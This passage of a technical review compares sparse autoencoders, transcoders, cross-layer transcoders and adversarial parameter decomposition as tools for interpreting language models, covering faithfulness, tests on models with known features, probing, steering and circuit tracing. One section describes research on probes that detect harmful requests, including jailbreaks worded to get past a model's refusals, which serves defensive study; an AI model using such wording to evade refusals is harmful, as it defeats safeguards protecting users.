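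Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) may do worse in this respect. In two public CLTs, the more closely a latent resembles a neuron, the less it writes to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not follow the model's computation. The result is consistent with the earlier concern that a CLT may skip steps, though a latent could combine several neurons and still be faithful.

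### Decomposing the weights themselves

A more direct way to use the model's own structure is to split up its weight matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The four core contributors work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a small remainder:

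$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$, like a transcoder latent. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. But the subcomponents have to add up to the original weights, so VPD can't introduce a computation the model lacks unless something else cancels it.

Training looks for subcomponents of which only a few matter for any one token:

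1. A separate network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs it).
2. The training code multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. Needed subcomponents keep their full strength, and the others can take any strength.
3. It runs the model with the altered weights and penalises the KL divergence from the original predictions.
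4. Further penalties keep the importances low, discourage subcomponents that are important on many tokens, and keep $\Delta$ small.

Some of the numbers $m_c$ are random, and gradient ascent chooses the others adversarially, to damage the predictions as much as possible. The decomposition therefore has to work for any combination of the subcomponents it marks as unimportant, not only when all of them are off.

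Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only tests removing them together could mark both as unimportant. An adversary would remove just one and shift the logit by 3, so VPD has to mark both as important or find a decomposition without the cancelling pair.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 stayed in use, and on average 205 were important for each token. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all subcomponents active and no remainder, and 2.94 with only the important ones active. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

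The adversarial guarantee is limited, since the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search but 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

### VPD against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and CLTs trained on the same small model. All of these methods use the model's structure, in different ways. The comparison did not include plain SAEs, so it does not test VPD against a purely post hoc method.

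The first comparison used transcoders trained in the usual way, on squared error, and replaced all four MLPs at once. At a given level of sparsity, VPD increased the model's loss less than the transcoders did, whether sparsity was measured by active units per module, active units per MLP output, or active parameters. The different counts are necessary because VPD splits each MLP into two matrices, while one CLT latent has several decoder vectors.

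This was not an equal contest. VPD trains on the model's final predictions, and the transcoders trained on the output of each MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on KL divergence as well, and VPD's overall lead disappeared. The ranking now depended on how they carried out the replacement. They used three protocols:

- **Error-propagating:** they replace all MLPs, and each transcoder reads a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier replacements.
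- **Clean-input:** they replace all MLPs, but each transcoder reads the residual stream of the original model.
- **Single-layer:** they replace one MLP at a time and average the results.

The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD with every subcomponent of non-zero importance switched on. A dash marks a value missing from the paper's text.

| Method and training | Error-propagating test | Clean-input test |
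|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | – | – |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

In the single-layer test, the transcoders trained one layer at a time increased the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, while VPD again increased it by 0.32 to 0.42. Inserting all four transcoders together increased the loss by 0.56 to 0.99.

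Each kind of transcoder matches or beats VPD at its best in the test it was trained for. In a test they weren't trained for, the same transcoders can do up to 20 times worse. A researcher who trained transcoders on clean inputs would conclude that VPD is far better if they tested only with propagated errors, and the opposite if they also tested on clean inputs. CLTs showed the same pattern.

A transcoder that copied its MLP accurately would do about equally well in all three tests. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with propagated errors learn to compensate for each other's mistakes. Their conclusion is convincing, and the behavior resembles that of an end-to-end SAE, which can produce the right prediction through the wrong intermediate computations. The results are not evidence against ordinary transcoders, because the ones in the table were trained on KL divergence.

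VPD is stable partly because it shares weights with the model and partly because its training covers many kinds of partial replacement. Training a transcoder on a random mixture of the three protocols would help to separate these causes. It is also puzzling that replacing only the MLPs with VPD's version increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42, while replacing both the MLPs and the attention matrices increased it by only 0.23 in the separate evaluation of the whole model.

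Bushnaq and colleagues measured interpretability with intruder detection, where random guessing is correct 20% of the time. VPD scored about as well as transcoders and CLTs trained on squared error, and better than those trained on KL divergence. It scored this well only after they ignored importances below 0.1. They justified the cut-off by showing that it barely affects the loss, but removing weak activations might raise the transcoders' scores too.

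VPD also needs the extra network to identify which subcomponents are important, whereas a transcoder latent's own encoder determines when it fires. The subcomponents describe what the weights do on a token, but the sparsity counts don't include the extra network.

### Capacity, splitting and consistency

When a transcoder gets more latents, it often splits a broad latent into several narrow ones. VPD's training should prevent this. If VPD split one subcomponent into ten near-copies and marked only one as important, random or adversarial masks would switch on some of the other nine, and the combined output would be too large.

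Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the standard number of subcomponents. The number that fired at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and loss were about the same. With transcoders and CLTs, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is VPD's clearest advantage in the comparison, since the user doesn't have to guess how many units the model needs.

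They also looked for splitting in the weights. Of the latents in the per-layer transcoder with about 4,000, 57% had more than one close match in the transcoder with about 32,000. The figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest VPD runs, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because VPD runs have few close matches of any kind.

The same problem appears when only the random seed changes. For each latent or subcomponent, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar vector in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities. With squared-error training, the average was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for CLTs. Per-layer transcoders trained on KL divergence averaged only 0.44. VPD was slightly higher, at 0.48 for the directions its subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read. The number of VPD subcomponents is stable across runs, but the subcomponents themselves differ.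 Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case runs should not be expected to agree.

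## Tests on models whose features are known

If a network has many equally faithful decompositions, two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Even if only one decomposition is right, the proxy scores available for ordinary models can't identify it. A direct test needs a model whose features researchers already know. Synthetic activations like those in SynthSAEBench have known directions, but no MLP computes them, so they can't be used to train a transcoder, which learns to imitate an MLP.

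The most direct test so far uses the Sparse Transformer, and the transcoder performs best by a wide margin. But this model suits transcoders unusually well, and results on other models with known features are more mixed.

### A language model with readable neurons

Korznikov and colleagues trained the Sparse Transformer on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. It has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Each MLP computes

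$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

Neuron $i$ reads the direction $k_i$, a row of $V_{\text{in}}$, and writes the direction $v_i$, a column of $V_{\text{out}}$. The model chosen from 35 trained versions with different widths and values of $K$ has 8,192 neurons per layer and $K=8$. Each of its MLP outputs is a sum of eight known vectors with positive weights, the form an SAE assumes. In this model, 3.5% of the neurons almost never fire. Doubling the width raised that share to 23%.

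The sum is exact whether or not anyone can interpret the neurons, but neurons no one can interpret would be a poor standard for an interpretability method. Korznikov and colleagues therefore measured detection on 100 randomly chosen neurons, in a balanced test where guessing scores 0.5. The neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width.

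They also looked for small groups of neurons that could reproduce a prediction with all other neurons switched off. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer kept at least 95% of the probability of the predicted word, with a median of 12. For some prompts, other neurons could also support the prediction, since the model still gave the word much of its original probability with the group removed.

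### How much of the true dictionary each method finds

At layer 2, the middle layer, Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the MLP's output and a transcoder on the same MLP. Both had 8,192 latents and $K=8$, like the MLP itself. To score them, they found the learned direction closest to each true one and averaged the cosine similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(v_i, r_j),$$

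where $r_j$ are the learned directions. Suppose the true directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the learned ones are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The best matches have cosines of 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9. Several true directions can share a best match. In this example, a single latent halfway between the two true directions would score 0.71 without separating them.

The transcoder scored 0.709 on the output directions and the SAE scored 0.465. The transcoder also had a lower normalised squared error, 0.010 compared with 0.038.

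Korznikov and colleagues give no score for a random dictionary, but 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions should score about 0.24 if the true directions are spread evenly. The transcoder scores about twice as far above that baseline as the other method. Neither method comes close to full recovery, and the averages don't show how the matches are distributed. A score of 0.709 could mean that every true direction has a match about 45 degrees away, or that about 62% have a perfect match and the rest are matched no better than chance.

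The ranking stayed the same when $K$ or the sparsity mechanism changed. The table gives averages over three seeds, with the transcoder first and the SAE second in each pair.

| Setting | Normalised error | Similarity to true output directions |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, $K=8$ | 0.009 / 0.036 | 0.709 / 0.464 |
| TopK, $K=4$ | 0.024 / 0.068 | 0.661 / 0.378 |
| TopK, $K=16$ | 0.007 / 0.025 | 0.720 / 0.469 |
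| BatchTopK, $K=8$ | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.701 / 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, $K=8$ | 0.036 / 0.053 | 0.559 / 0.365 |

The similarities varied by at most 0.0002 between seeds, so random variation in training the decompositions doesn't explain the gap. But all the runs use the same language model, and another Sparse Transformer might give a different gap.

Better reconstruction doesn't fully explain the gap either. The transcoder with $K=4$ and the SAE with $K=16$ have nearly the same error, but the transcoder scores 0.661 and the SAE 0.469. The Matryoshka versions recover the fewest directions at $K=8$, although Matryoshka SAEs did best in SynthSAEBench.

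The transcoder's input directions match the neurons' input directions less well, with a score of 0.564 in the first setting. An SAE on MLP outputs can't recover these directions at all.

### Why the autoencoder does worse

Korznikov and colleagues find the result counterintuitive, because the transcoder has the harder task and the SAE could have learned the true output directions as its decoder. They suggest that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the model's computation, and that having to reproduce the MLP's behaviour prevents a transcoder from doing so. They did not test this explanation separately.

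The puzzle is smaller than it looks, because a correct decoder is only half of an SAE. The encoder also has to work out which eight neurons were active from the 256 numbers in their sum. If the true directions have length 1 and latent $j$ reads along $v_j$, it receives

$$v_j\cdot y = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. The second term is interference from the other active neurons. With eight random directions active at strength 1, it is typically about 0.18 for an inactive neuron, but the largest value among the 8,000 or so inactive neurons is about 0.67. A neuron active at half strength would then usually lose its place in the top eight to one that isn't active. Training can reduce the interference, but a linear encoder can't remove all of it.

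The transcoder doesn't have this problem. If it learns the neurons' input directions, it selects the right eight and its error is zero. So the SAE's task may be easier at first, but the SAE may be unable to reach zero error even with the right decoder. Fixing an SAE's decoder at the true directions and training only the encoder would show how much of the gap comes from this limitation. A stronger encoder might help, though in SynthSAEBench the flexible encoder of matching pursuit SAEs reduced error without recovering more true features.

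Korznikov and colleagues anticipate the objection that the transcoder wins because it has the same form as the MLP. They reply that it also wins with $K=4$, $K=16$, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, where its form no longer matches. This is only partly convincing, because those variants change how many latents fire or how training groups them, but every transcoder still has 8,192 units that each read one direction and write another, just like the MLP. The neurons' own weights would remain a good solution in most of these variants.

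### From the testbed to ordinary models

MLPs in ordinary models don't keep only eight neurons per token, and their neurons often respond to unrelated things. If a transcoder's advantage depends on matching the MLP's form, it should be smaller in these models. On reconstruction, it is well below the nearly fourfold difference in error on the Sparse Transformer. *Gemma Scope* reports that, at the same L0, its transcoders increase the model's loss more than its MLP-output SAEs do. It lists Gemma's gated MLPs and errors in either implementation as possible reasons for the difference from earlier results. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained both methods with identical architectures and settings on FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates images. In six comparisons, the transcoders' balance of error and sparsity was comparable to the SAEs' or modestly better.

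That doesn't rule out a large advantage in finding the right directions, because error and recovery don't always improve together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found neuron copies in ordinary models, which is some evidence that transcoders recover real units there too. But the units of interest in an ordinary model may be features spread over many neurons, and the Sparse Transformer comparison doesn't test recovery of those.

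Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues could be extended into such a test. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192-neuron MLP of layer 2, and it reached a normalised error of 0.078. They measured how strongly each dense neuron fires when each original neuron is active. About 20 dense neurons account for 80% of an original neuron's total, while each dense neuron draws 80% of its total from about 150 original neurons. One dense neuron mixes neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. This is close to what the superposition hypothesis describes. Training an SAE and a transcoder on the dense MLP would show whether either can recover the original neurons from such a mixture, but they did not do this.

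Knowing the width and sparsity helps both methods, but in a real model nobody knows how many features there are or how many are active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found in toy models that SAEs learn incorrect features when their L0 is wrong. On the Sparse Transformer, setting $K$ to half the true value hurt recovery for both methods, while doubling it helped slightly. Korznikov and colleagues did not vary the number of latents.

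The model is also very small, and they report that its neurons mostly capture surface patterns, character states and simple story conventions. They compared the methods at only one layer, so we don't know how the methods compare at early or late layers. They trained the SAE on MLP outputs, so the result can't be extended to SAEs on the residual stream, which have to represent much more than one MLP's contribution.

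### Board games and compiled programs

No other test with known features trains an SAE and a transcoder on the same MLP. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest. It uses a six-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello on a 6×6 board. The known features come from the rules of the game and include which squares are occupied and which moves came before.

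Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP and an SAE on the residual stream after each layer. For each latent, a decision tree then used about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game to predict whether the latent would fire. An F1 score above 0.99 means the tree describes the latent almost perfectly. The table gives the share of latents above that threshold and above a lower one, again with the transcoder first.

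| Layer | F1 above 0.99 (%) | F1 above 0.90 (%) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1 / 35.8 | 84.9 / 50.2 | 13.6 / 29.7 |
| 1 | 16.7 / 28.2 | 75.7 / 61.1 | 10.3 / 45.4 |
| 2 | 10.4 / 20.7 | 67.5 / 63.8 | 16.8 / 37.4 |
| 3 | 4.9 / 15.4 | 48.7 / 63.5 | 19.2 / 24.0 |
| 4 | 4.1 / 10.2 | 57.6 / 59.1 | 29.9 / 22.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 / 6.8 | 70.8 / 43.3 | 227.9 / 256.1 |

With the strict threshold, the transcoder leads only at layer 0. With the looser one, it leads at four of the six layers, though Zhang notes that many of the looser fits at layer 5 use deep trees that a person couldn't really follow.

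The comparison doesn't show which method is better, because the two decompose different things. Several of the SAE's best-explained latents represent the fact that nobody has yet played on a certain square, which the residual stream can carry through many layers. A transcoder represents only what one MLP adds. Zhang also trained both methods on the model's prediction loss, so the SAEs are end-to-end and not purely post hoc. A latent that matches a rule of Othello isn't necessarily a unit of the model, which may use other shortcuts to find legal moves.

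Earlier board-game tests covered only SAEs. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) scored them by how well their latents reveal the board in chess and Othello models. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same scores and found little difference between SAE designs, so these scores might not distinguish transcoders from SAEs either.

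Compiled transformers have the clearest known structure, because a program called Tracr translates readable code into their weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tested an SAE-based method on four such models, and the method identified the relevant parts of the attention heads perfectly. The test included no transcoder, and it covered only which components matter, not which features they compute.

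### Toy models in which transcoders go wrong

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal, preliminary note, uses a counterexample to show that a transcoder can learn convenient but false features. The toy model computes the absolute value of each input, $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$, so two latents per dimension reproduce it exactly. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these latents.

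Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the vector $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$. The correct solution uses three active latents for $p$. The transcoder instead learned an extra latent that fires on $p$ and writes all of it, which is sparser than using three. The original model treats $p$ like any other input, so the extra latent describes something the transcoder memorised.

The false latent shows up in the derivatives. In the true function, the first output depends only on the first input, but with the memorising latent active, it also depends on the second and third. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians,

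$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 ,$$

which training can estimate cheaply with random vectors. The penalty removed the memorising latent, although some of the other latents remained slightly off. He did not train an SAE, so the experiment doesn't show whether transcoders are more or less prone to such errors. It does show that predicting a layer's output from its input is not enough to guarantee the right features.

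*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows another way cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can fail. In a toy model that computes a logical formula in several steps, a CLT can replace those steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that give the same output, which a per-layer transcoder can't do. For example, the first layer might compute whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second whether both are true. A CLT latent that activates on a whole combination of inputs at the first layer can write the final answer into the second layer's output. That latent is already active, so the extra write doesn't increase L0, and the CLT needs one fewer latent at the second layer.

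## Tests on practical tasks: probing, steering and circuit tracing

A decomposition that gets some features wrong can still be useful if it helps someone do a task better than simpler tools would. Researchers have most often tested decompositions on detecting a concept in a model's activations, steering the model's output, and tracing how the model reaches an answer. Many of these tests include SAEs but no transcoders, so they measure how well the purely post hoc baseline performs but can't show which kind of method works better.

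### Classifying text from activations

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes on SAE latents work better than probes on raw activations. They did not test transcoders. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Their main results use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe used 16 or 128 latents, selected in much the same way as in SAEBench. The baselines were logistic regression on raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

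If you try many SAE probes and report the best test score, some will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by simulating a practitioner who chooses a method for each task using validation data and only then sees the test score. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes were unavailable.

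An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. Any advantage has to come from making the right rule easier to find when the training data are scarce or misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore repeated the test with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes, and with up to half of the labels scrambled. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these settings. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

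To find out why, they had a language model rank the eight latents behind a probe by relevance, on three of these tasks. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, so some of the other latents had probably picked up accidental patterns. (The paper says that the AUC on the third task also rose, by 0.077, but then concludes that this task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the AUC fell.)

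*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks like these, as the SAEBench results also suggest. Other researchers later found that neurons did at least as well as transcoders on the same 113 tasks. SAEs and transcoders on the same MLP also scored about equally on sparse probing. These results give little reason to expect transcoders to beat logistic regression where SAEs failed, although none of the comparisons tests this directly.

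### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar negative results for a more practical task, detecting prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. These prompts included jailbreaks, which use special wording to get past a model's refusals. The researchers trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also placed harmful text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count its words, so that a probe could not rely on harmful vocabulary alone.

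A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999 on prompts of a different kind from those in its training data. A probe on the best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar kind. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap.

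Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe with few inputs is less able to learn accidental patterns. In a discussion of the post, Sam Marks objected that even a perfect decomposition might not help. In his view, the experiment tests the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

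The objection is fair for sparse probes, but it doesn't apply to another of the team's experiments, in which they trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar prompts these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after finetuning. The SAE had therefore lost or distorted information needed for the task.

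The SAEs did help the team clean their data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated them from the harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Correcting such flaws also improved the training data for the linear probe, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary linear probe.

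These and other negative results led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. The team also predicted that transcoders and crosscoders were unlikely to transform the field soon. It reports no experiments with either method, so this is a judgement about a family of techniques, not a test result.

### Steering towards a concept

To steer a model, researchers change its activations so that its answers include some concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. They took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and scored the answers to the other half.

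A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The benchmark also tests concept detection, with difficult negative examples that use a related word in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four layers. The methods tested do not include transcoders.

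| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduce, trains one direction for detection and steering together. Difference in means needs no training. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. On average it steers better than the SAE, but it did better in only 59% of the comparisons on individual concepts.

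Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples made detection much better and steering slightly worse. Many of the automatic descriptions were evidently poor. But detection uses the encoder and steering uses the decoder, so a better description of when a latent fires doesn't provide a better direction for steering. Similarly, the linear probe is one of the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer.

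In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They looked for latents that match the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They treated each latent as a classifier that predicts a tag if the latent fires on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They dropped latents that scored low on a separate measure of influence on the output, kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. The selected latents steered Gemma-2-9B nearly as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting.

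This shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well. It is weaker evidence that an SAE will have a good latent for a concept someone needs, because Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that the SAE represents clearly, while the LoRA baseline had to steer towards the concepts on AxBench's list. Their method also needs labelled data, so it loses one of the main advantages of an SAE. They say that AxBench used a single steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so a single strength can't explain the difference.

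Their way of steering also shows what a steering test measures. They encode the activation $x$, set latent $f$ from its value $z_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error. Everything else in the dictionary cancels:

$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + \bigl(x-\hat{x}(z)\bigr) = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f ,$$

where $z'$ is the changed set of latents and $d_f$ is the decoder direction. A poor reconstruction therefore does no harm, and all that matters is whether $d_f$ is a good direction and $\alpha$ a good strength. Researchers could enter a transcoder's decoder directions in the same benchmark. Among the architecture-aware methods, the gradient SAE comes closest to having had such a test. Its latents promoted their own top tokens much more strongly than TopK latents did, but that is a far easier goal than a fluent answer about a chosen concept.

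### One latent can have many effects

Steering with a fixed direction works best if the direction does the same thing in every text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this for three kinds of SAE on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They took texts in which a latent was active, removed the latent from the reconstruction, and recorded how every logit changed. If $\Delta_i$ is the vector of logit changes in text $i$, then the average similarity over $n$ texts is

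$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k).$$

$C$ is 1 for a latent that always pushes the output in the same direction and close to 0 for one whose effects point in unrelated directions.

Hoang and colleagues first examined latents that help to edit a city's country in RAVEL. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 passed the test for a single shared direction. Depending on the kind of SAE, between 14% and 36% of the latents had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. More than half fitted none of the patterns they tested for.

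They also selected latents that fire on nearly every example of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only 3 of 239 had a single shared direction. This is expected because a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time. Such latents can still strongly affect accuracy. Removing nine of them from a TopK SAE reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average.

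The exact counts depend on the thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose, and many latents had too little data to be labeled. Removing a latent is also a smaller change than steering usually requires.

The study tested only SAE directions, so its result doesn't show a weakness specific to SAEs. Removing a latent always changes the residual stream along the same line, $-z_f d_f$. The effect varies because later layers respond to that change differently in different texts, and a change along a direction from a transcoder or a difference in means would pass through the same layers. At the last state of the residual stream, no later layers remain, so removing a latent there would change the logits in the same direction in every text, apart from the effect of normalisation.

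### Following a computation through an MLP

Circuit tracing has a different aim, which is to find the features that together produce a behaviour and the connections between them. MLPs are the main obstacle. Suppose $z$ is an SAE latent before an MLP and $z'$ is an SAE latent after it. A common estimate of how much $z$ contributes to $z'$ multiplies its activation by a derivative that passes through the MLP's output $y$:

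$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last factor depends on which of the MLP's neurons are active, so it changes from text to text. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a latent for Polish surnames is important for a later latent on one text, but this doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many texts gives a more general picture but no longer explains any one of them.

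A transcoder avoids the problem because the same latent reads the MLP's input and writes its output. Nothing in between needs a derivative. If latent $i$ writes along $d_i$ and latent $j$ in a later layer reads along $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text; the dot product is the same on every text. If the dot product is 0.4 and latent $i$ has an activation of 3 on this token, the latent contributes 1.2. Dunefsky and colleagues use a similar product to find the vocabulary tokens that most directly activate a latent. For one latent in GPT2-small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish and other European surnames.

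These fixed connections have limits. A large dot product between two latents doesn't matter if they are never active on the same text. The method also takes attention patterns as given, a gap that Lorsa is meant to fill. Most importantly, the connections are part of the transcoder, so they describe the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it correctly.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the approach by working out what latents respond to without seeing any of the texts that activate them. In the case they describe most fully, they traced the latent's connections back to a semicolon at the current token and to a year, a surname and an opening bracket before it. They guessed that the latent fires on semicolons between academic citations. The texts that activate it, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this. They did not repeat the exercise with SAEs, so it shows that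 the method can work but not how much better it is than using SAEs.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons on a circuit that other researchers had already studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small tends to complete the second year with a number above 37. They ran 100 such prompts and ranked the latents and neurons of one late MLP by how much their activations varied. They kept only the top few and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder preserved the behaviour better than the neurons, and a handful of latents recovered most of the behaviour. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raises all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not quite match the original model.

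### Circuits from autoencoders and from neurons

Researchers can also trace circuits with SAEs if they accept estimates that hold only for the texts at hand. The best-known example is the work on sparse feature circuits by Marks and colleagues (2024), who applied their method to a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when predicting people's professions from short biographies. A person read what the latents in the circuit responded to and switched off those related to gender.

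Marks argues that the method is impressive because it removes the bias without any data that separate gender from profession, which a linear probe for gender would need. But other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on this task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still thinks the approach could solve problems of this kind where almost nothing else would. That may be true, but showing it would require a task where no simple edit to the text gives the same result.

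Neurons are also a stronger baseline than the comparison on years suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that Arora and colleagues (2026) applied transcoder attribution methods to raw MLP neurons and, in some settings, found circuits as sparse and as faithful to the model as those built from learned latents. Choosing neurons by how much they influence a particular answer tests them better than ranking them by how much their activations vary.

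Shabalin and Piotrowski offer a likely reason. They built attribution graphs from transcoders and from neurons to map how the active units on a prompt influence each other and the output. The two kinds of graph often contained matching units. In the last third of the layers, latents that nearly copy a neuron made up at least 40% of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders they tested. In early layers the share was 33% or less. Transcoders therefore seem most likely to add something beyond neurons in early layers, and for the rare word pairs that single neurons don't capture.

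They also used neurons to study distress in Gemma 3 27B, meaning signs of strong negative emotion in the model's responses. The graph contained neurons that respond to apologies and to distress. They selected these neurons with the help of a language model that filtered the candidates for these themes, so the example shows that neuron graphs can be readable, but not how often they are.

### When the task decides the method

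For monitoring and editing, the choice of which activations to decompose matters more than the training objective. Suppose earlier layers have written a feature into the residual stream with strength 5, and the next MLP adds 1 in the same direction. Switching off a transcoder latent for that MLP leaves the 5 in place. An SAE on the residual stream after the MLP can represent the full 6 with one latent, so switching off that latent removes all of it.

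For tracing, however, transcoders have the advantage, because transcoders at each layer would show what each MLP added to the feature. The SAE's single latent doesn't show that most of the feature came from earlier layers.

This argument is stronger for removing a feature than for adding one, because a direction from any method can be added to the residual stream. It also depends on where the two methods are usually trained, since an SAE trained on an MLP's output has the same limitation as a transcoder.

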